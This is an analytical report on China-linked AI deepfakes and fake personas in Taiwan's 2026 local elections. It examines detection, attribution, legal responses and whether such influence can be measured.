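Journalists from the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter traced more than 500 fake videos about the DPP to one China-linked network. 洪 (2026) summarises their findings in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Most of the videos carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. They had tens of millions of views from May 2025 onwards, and more than half of those views came in the four months before the election.

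The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied the allegation and took legal action. Other videos claimed that President Lai Ching-te had an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which the presidential office denied. The network also revived an old rumour that former president Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, although the university had confirmed in 2019 that the degree was genuine.

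Many of the videos made no claim that a fact-checker could correct. They showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes, and Tsai doing a popular dance. Someone who laughs at the dance probably knows it is fake but may think less of Tsai anyway. This may also explain why the network found an audience when the news anchors had not, since people are more likely to share a video of a politician dancing than a lecture about that politician.

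Taiwanese fact-checkers had confirmed by 8 November that the drug video was a deepfake, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026), so voters had at least 20 days to find the correction. But the available accounts do not give the number of views before and after the correction, so nobody can say whether it slowed the video's spread, let alone changed anyone's mind about Shen.

Another group of AI videos accused Shen of bullying people as a student. A fact-checker can prove that the footage is AI-generated, but proving that Shen never bullied anyone at school is much harder. A viewer who learns that the footage is fake can still believe the accusation.

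### Personas that waited for months

Researchers at Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab looked for fake personas rather than fake videos, according to a New York Times report summarised in webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). They used a tool built at Vanderbilt that compares the language patterns, tone and word choice of human users with those of automated accounts. In October and November, it identified three kinds of inauthentic activity, which the researchers described as traditional, AI-powered and hybrid.

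They called some of the hybrid accounts "cyberborgs". These combined AI-generated images with human-written posts, and some were active mainly during business hours. Some accounts spent months posting provocative AI images on Instagram to gain followers, then gradually introduced politics on Threads as the election approached. Others slipped pro-unification messages in among posts about food, animals and celebrities.

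Some personas appeared to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's messages. A volunteer who read only their posts might have taken them for DPP supporters, so the connections between accounts were the better clue.

Preparing accounts for months also removes one of the simplest warning signs, that an account is only a few weeks old. By contrast, most of the 2,700 accounts on the government's list were new, had no followers and gave China as their location. Officials told Reuters that they had found no similar accounts on Instagram, where the personas in Vanderbilt's research had built their audiences. The officials and the researchers may have been looking at different operations, or the officials may have missed the accounts that were prepared more carefully.

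The same bias could affect the researchers. A tool that looks for differences between human and machine writing will miss a persona whose writing shows none, and a person who rewrites AI drafts can remove many of them. The accounts defenders find are therefore likely to be less convincing than those they miss.

Doublethink Lab published its own count on 4 December, six days after the vote. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that the accounts were mostly critical of the DPP, and that posts by 100 of them had more than 25 million views, an average of more than 250,000 per account. An account with that many views probably matters more than hundreds with no followers, which is another reason to distrust the number of removals as a measure of success.

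However, one person can account for many views. If 500,000 users each saw 50 of the posts, the total would be 25 million views. Those users might also have been committed opponents of the DPP before seeing the posts, because ranking algorithms often show people more of what they already like.

### No evidence of individual targeting

The Vanderbilt researchers had expected that people might use technology like GoLaxy's to send different messages to people with different views, but their 2026 investigation found no evidence that anyone had done so in Taiwan.

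Operators may have seen little point in using personal data. Laboratory experiments suggest that it adds only slightly to an AI's persuasive power, and a funny public video can reach a large audience without any data on its viewers. The National Security Bureau said that China used AI to gather information on current affairs, candidates' policies and polls, but this research helps an operator choose a subject for a campaign and does not require data on individual voters.

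The other possibility is that the targeting happened where the researchers couldn't see it. They can use a language tool to compare public posts, but not to examine private messages they don't have, such as one sent to a shopkeeper in Tainan or weeks of conversation with a new friend on LINE. To find those, researchers would need recipients to donate their messages or a platform to search its own records.

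Nearly all the evidence from 2026 comes from public networks, so it tests defences against volume, variation and fake participants but provides almost no information about private persuasion. Before the campaign, the DPP warned that Beijing might use AI to target groups of voters and release fabricated recordings shortly before polling day. The lack of evidence for individual targeting is mildly reassuring, but an operation conducted only through private conversations would have left the same public record.

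### Who acted, and when

The table lists the main publicly known events. Some dates are those of news reports, so the work they describe must have begun earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What defenders found or did |
|---|---|
| March | Meta reported removing a network from China that posed as Taiwanese |
| 7 April | The National Security Bureau warned of interference |
| October | The bureau reported 2.5 million disputed or false items |
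| 28 October | A Kuomintang candidate disowned a fake campaign poster |
| By 8 November | Fact-checkers identified the Shen drug video as a deepfake |
| By 16 November | Police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation |
| 20 November | Reuters reported the nearly 2,700 Threads accounts and Meta's removals |
| By 25 November | BBC Verify and The Reporter published their investigation |
| 28 November | Taiwan voted |
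| 4 December | Reports appeared of Doublethink Lab's count |

The early warnings were accurate but general. New Kerala's *Taiwan Warns of Chinese Election Meddling via AI Disinfo and Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes the April warning about AI disinformation, suspicious accounts and attacks on government networks. The warning gave voters almost eight months' notice of interference but did not identify which videos to distrust.

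In Meta's March case, according to Jao, the network used internet connections in Taiwan to hide its origin and spent $15,000 on advertising, paying in Hong Kong, Chinese and Taiwanese currency. It seems to have relied more on manual coordination than on AI. Platforms can see payments and connections that volunteers can't, so they can expose such a network even if every post reads as if a Taiwanese person wrote it.

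The detailed investigations came late. The BBC published its findings on the deepfake network in the last week of the campaign, about 18 months after the network became active in May 2025. Doublethink Lab's count came too late to inform any voter. Investigators need time to avoid accusing innocent people, but voters may have made up their minds before the findings are published.

Taiwan's Central Election Commission also ran advertisements in November warning voters about AI deepfakes. This was a reasonable form of prebunking because it didn't depend on identifying every video. But many of the videos had already been circulating for months, so some viewers will have seen the false claims before the warning.

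### Police, prosecutors and an unused law

*Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November. Judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them further, with 193 Taiwanese suspects. Smears against candidates and their associates were the most common type. Other cases involved invented polls, fake government notices, misleading voting information and rumours of fraud. Cases rose rapidly in October and November.

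The nationality of the suspects points to the main weakness of criminal law as a defence against a foreign operation. Police can question someone in Taichung who reposts a video, but not the person abroad who made it. On 7 June, a man surnamed Wu reposted a fake photograph of Shen. Four months later, prosecutors deferred his prosecution for two years on condition that he attend legal education sessions, according to the Taipei Times article *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). The conditions may make Wu more careful, but they don't affect the source of the photograph.

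Prosecutors had set up a task force on deepfakes before the election, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a reporting network for August. Jao objects that both concentrate on fake content and pay too little attention to how accounts work together to spread it. Someone who made 500 videos can make another 500, but may find it harder to replace a network of accounts that have followers.

Taiwan has had a law specifically for election deepfakes since 2023. Lin (2026) explains the procedure in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*. A candidate asks the police to examine a video or recording. If the police confirm it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it. Platforms that don't comply within two days risk a fine from the election commission.

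By October 2026, nobody had used it. Lin blames safeguards that lawmakers included to protect free speech. The timetable is also too slow for a campaign. If police had confirmed a deepfake at 6 p.m. on the Thursday before the vote and the candidate had immediately demanded its removal, the platform could have left it up until 6 p.m. on Saturday, two hours after the polls closed. The police examination would have taken additional time before that.

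If a faster law required platforms to delete a video within an hour of a candidate's complaint, candidates could use it against satire or genuine recordings. Taiwan has plenty of domestic political satire. In July, for example, a satirist affiliated with the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, released a video about a cooking-oil scandal. Voters would be worse off if officials treated such a video as a foreign attack.

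### How strong is the link to China?

To link a suspicious account to a state-backed operation, investigators have to show that the account is fake, that someone in China runs it, and that the Chinese government pays for or directs the work. The published clues are better evidence for the first two points than for the third.

| Clue | What it suggests | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A profile gives China as its location | Someone there runs the account | Ordinary users and spammers live there too |
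| A "Taiwanese" account uses simplified characters | The writer is used to mainland text | Some people in Taiwan grew up on the mainland |
| Names follow a pattern | One operator made the accounts in bulk | Sellers of fake followers do the same |
| Posts appear in office hours | Somebody is doing this as a job | Taiwan and China share a time zone, so it could be a Taiwanese firm |

The clues are much stronger together than separately. A Taiwanese marketing firm might post during office hours, but it probably wouldn't also write in simplified characters. BBC Verify and The Reporter found this combination, along with accounts linked to Borderless, a Chinese company. The National Security Bureau had previously accused Borderless of information operations against Taiwan, so the evidence from those accounts depends partly on the government's judgement.

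Wen and Shih reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency on the Boundless Group of Qinhuangdao, which may be the same company under another English name. An expert told them that the company used AI to rewrite Chinese articles for Taiwanese readers and spread them through lifestyle pages, which turned to politics at election time. The expert linked the pages to the company by their posting patterns, their administrators' location and how they steered traffic.

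A company like this could be working for the government or seeking clicks, since mockery of a ruling party is popular almost everywhere. Austin Wang, the political scientist whose team found the leftover AI prompt, told Chew that China-based content farms usually post about topics like health but suddenly take up Chinese narratives "when needed". His team saw a similar change just before the elections of 2022 and 2024. This repeated timing makes a purely commercial explanation less likely, though political posts also draw more clicks around elections.

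The way China organises propaganda makes direct proof of Beijing's role unlikely. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes party and military bodies that set the message but rarely spread it themselves. Other bodies direct content farms, and Doublethink Lab's research describes the campaigns as decentralised. An investigator who identifies the company behind a page may therefore never find an order from Beijing.

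Police were more cautious than the security bureau. Asked whether the election disinformation came from China, Kuo Shih-chieh, the deputy head of the National Police Agency, said this was hard to determine because the people behind it used tools such as virtual private networks to hide their location. But he said foreign forces were trying to interfere.

Beijing has repeatedly denied interfering in Taiwan's elections, and its Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond to Reuters about the findings of October and November. Beijing accuses the DPP of promoting separatism and using tension with China for political gain. The denial is weak evidence, because a government running a covert operation would also deny it. But the charge that the DPP gains politically from the issue deserves an answer, and some Taiwanese also make it.

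### Who watches the monitors?

Puma Shen chaired Doublethink Lab before he entered parliament for the DPP in 2024. In 2026 he was the party's candidate in Taipei and the main target of the deepfakes, while Doublethink Lab was among the main sources on Chinese interference. A KMT voter could reasonably ask whether Doublethink Lab was neutral.

This past connection doesn't make the findings wrong. Doublethink Lab published its count of Threads accounts after the vote, too late to help Shen. BBC Verify and The Reporter also found a network that attacked the DPP and portrayed some KMT candidates favourably. The Vanderbilt study is less useful as an independent check because Doublethink Lab took part in it.

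Researchers' choice of where to look could still bias the results. Those who begin by searching for attacks on the DPP will mostly find attacks on the DPP. They could avoid this by first selecting accounts by behaviour, such as having been created in batches, and then counting which parties those accounts attack. Publishing the list of accounts and the selection rules would let sceptics repeat the work.

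The government's position is more awkward because the security bureau serves a DPP president, and its reports described a foreign campaign against the DPP in the middle of an election. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Radio Free Asia that the party would be watching for disinformation that hurt its prospects and for clues that might connect that disinformation to China. The party has an interest in such warnings, but they can still be true, and Yang also thought that Taiwan had good reason to worry.

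The KMT rejects the label "pro-China" and said in February that it opposed interference by outside powers. Its candidates were targets too. A fake film poster showed Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating "three evils" (Shen and two other candidates). Chiang's office reported it to the police and said on 28 October that his campaign had not made it. The poster could have hurt both sides by making Chiang look violent and Shen look hateful.

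Suspicion of fake accounts became a line of attack in the campaign. In mid-October, Facebook fan pages filled with posters celebrating Shen's popularity. Hou Han-ting, a Taipei councillor from the small New Party, implied that money and online trolls were behind them. The posters might have come from real supporters or from a paid campaign. Chew raises the possibility of "fake support", which could also be a way to discredit a candidate. Meanwhile, the accounts that SET News described were spreading false stories about unpaid bills for online trolls. A voter who concluded that all political enthusiasm was fake would believe roughly what Taiwanese security officials say China wants voters to believe.

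After the vote, the DPP gave a much broader account of interference. SET News reported on 6 December that the party's China affairs department had listed as interference not only fake accounts and AI videos but also subsidised trips to China, threats against candidates, and the alleged foreign funding of a candidate. Prosecutors were investigating some of these cases. The party also complained of negative stories about George Soros and solar panels on reservoirs in the last days before the vote. A false story about Soros could well be part of an operation, but many Taiwanese sincerely object to solar panels on reservoirs, and foreign operators benefit from that argument whether or not they started it.

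Reuters and the Taiwanese research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly amplified Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians linked to the KMT. These critics are real people who are entitled to their opinions. Deleting fake accounts does not stop Chinese television from quoting them, and fact-checkers should not try to stop it.

### What the vote can and cannot settle

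The KMT started from a strong position, having won 14 of the mayoral and county posts in 2022, compared with five for the DPP. In August, Yang said forecasts again had the KMT winning more counties, although the DPP could challenge it seriously in several. Local elections in Taiwan usually depend more on domestic issues than on China. In 2022, the DPP campaigned on resisting Beijing and had its worst local result in years.

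Given that history, the election results cannot show whether the operation or the defences worked, just as they could not in 2018 or 2020. Voters had many domestic reasons for their choices, and there is no county unexposed to the operation to compare with the rest.

The race for Yunlin County chief ended with a gap of 173 votes, and SET News ran a headline about a recount due on 7 December. The result would have been reversed if 87 people had switched from the winner to the runner-up, or if 174 of the winner's supporters had stayed at home, as the disappointed "voters" on Threads were encouraging people to do.

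An operation could plausibly shift 174 votes, but so could heavy rain or a bus breakdown. In a county of several hundred thousand voters, 174 votes is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. A small amount of persuasion matters most in close races, but no available method could detect it there.

Researchers would learn more from measuring voters' beliefs than from counting the seats each party won. They could have asked the same voters in August and November whether they believed that Lai had a green card, and whether they believed a similar rumour invented for the survey. If belief in the green card had risen while belief in the invented rumour stayed flat, the videos would be a likely cause. Asking these voters whether they had seen the official denial would have given a first indication of whether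 it helped, although people who look up denials differ from people who don't.

The effect on turnout would need a similar study, because officials believed that one aim was to make people give up on voting. Turnout could also fall because of bad weather or dull candidates, so the researchers would have to check whether people who saw many of the posts were less likely to vote than similar people who saw few. This would be difficult without help from Meta, which has the data on which users saw the posts.
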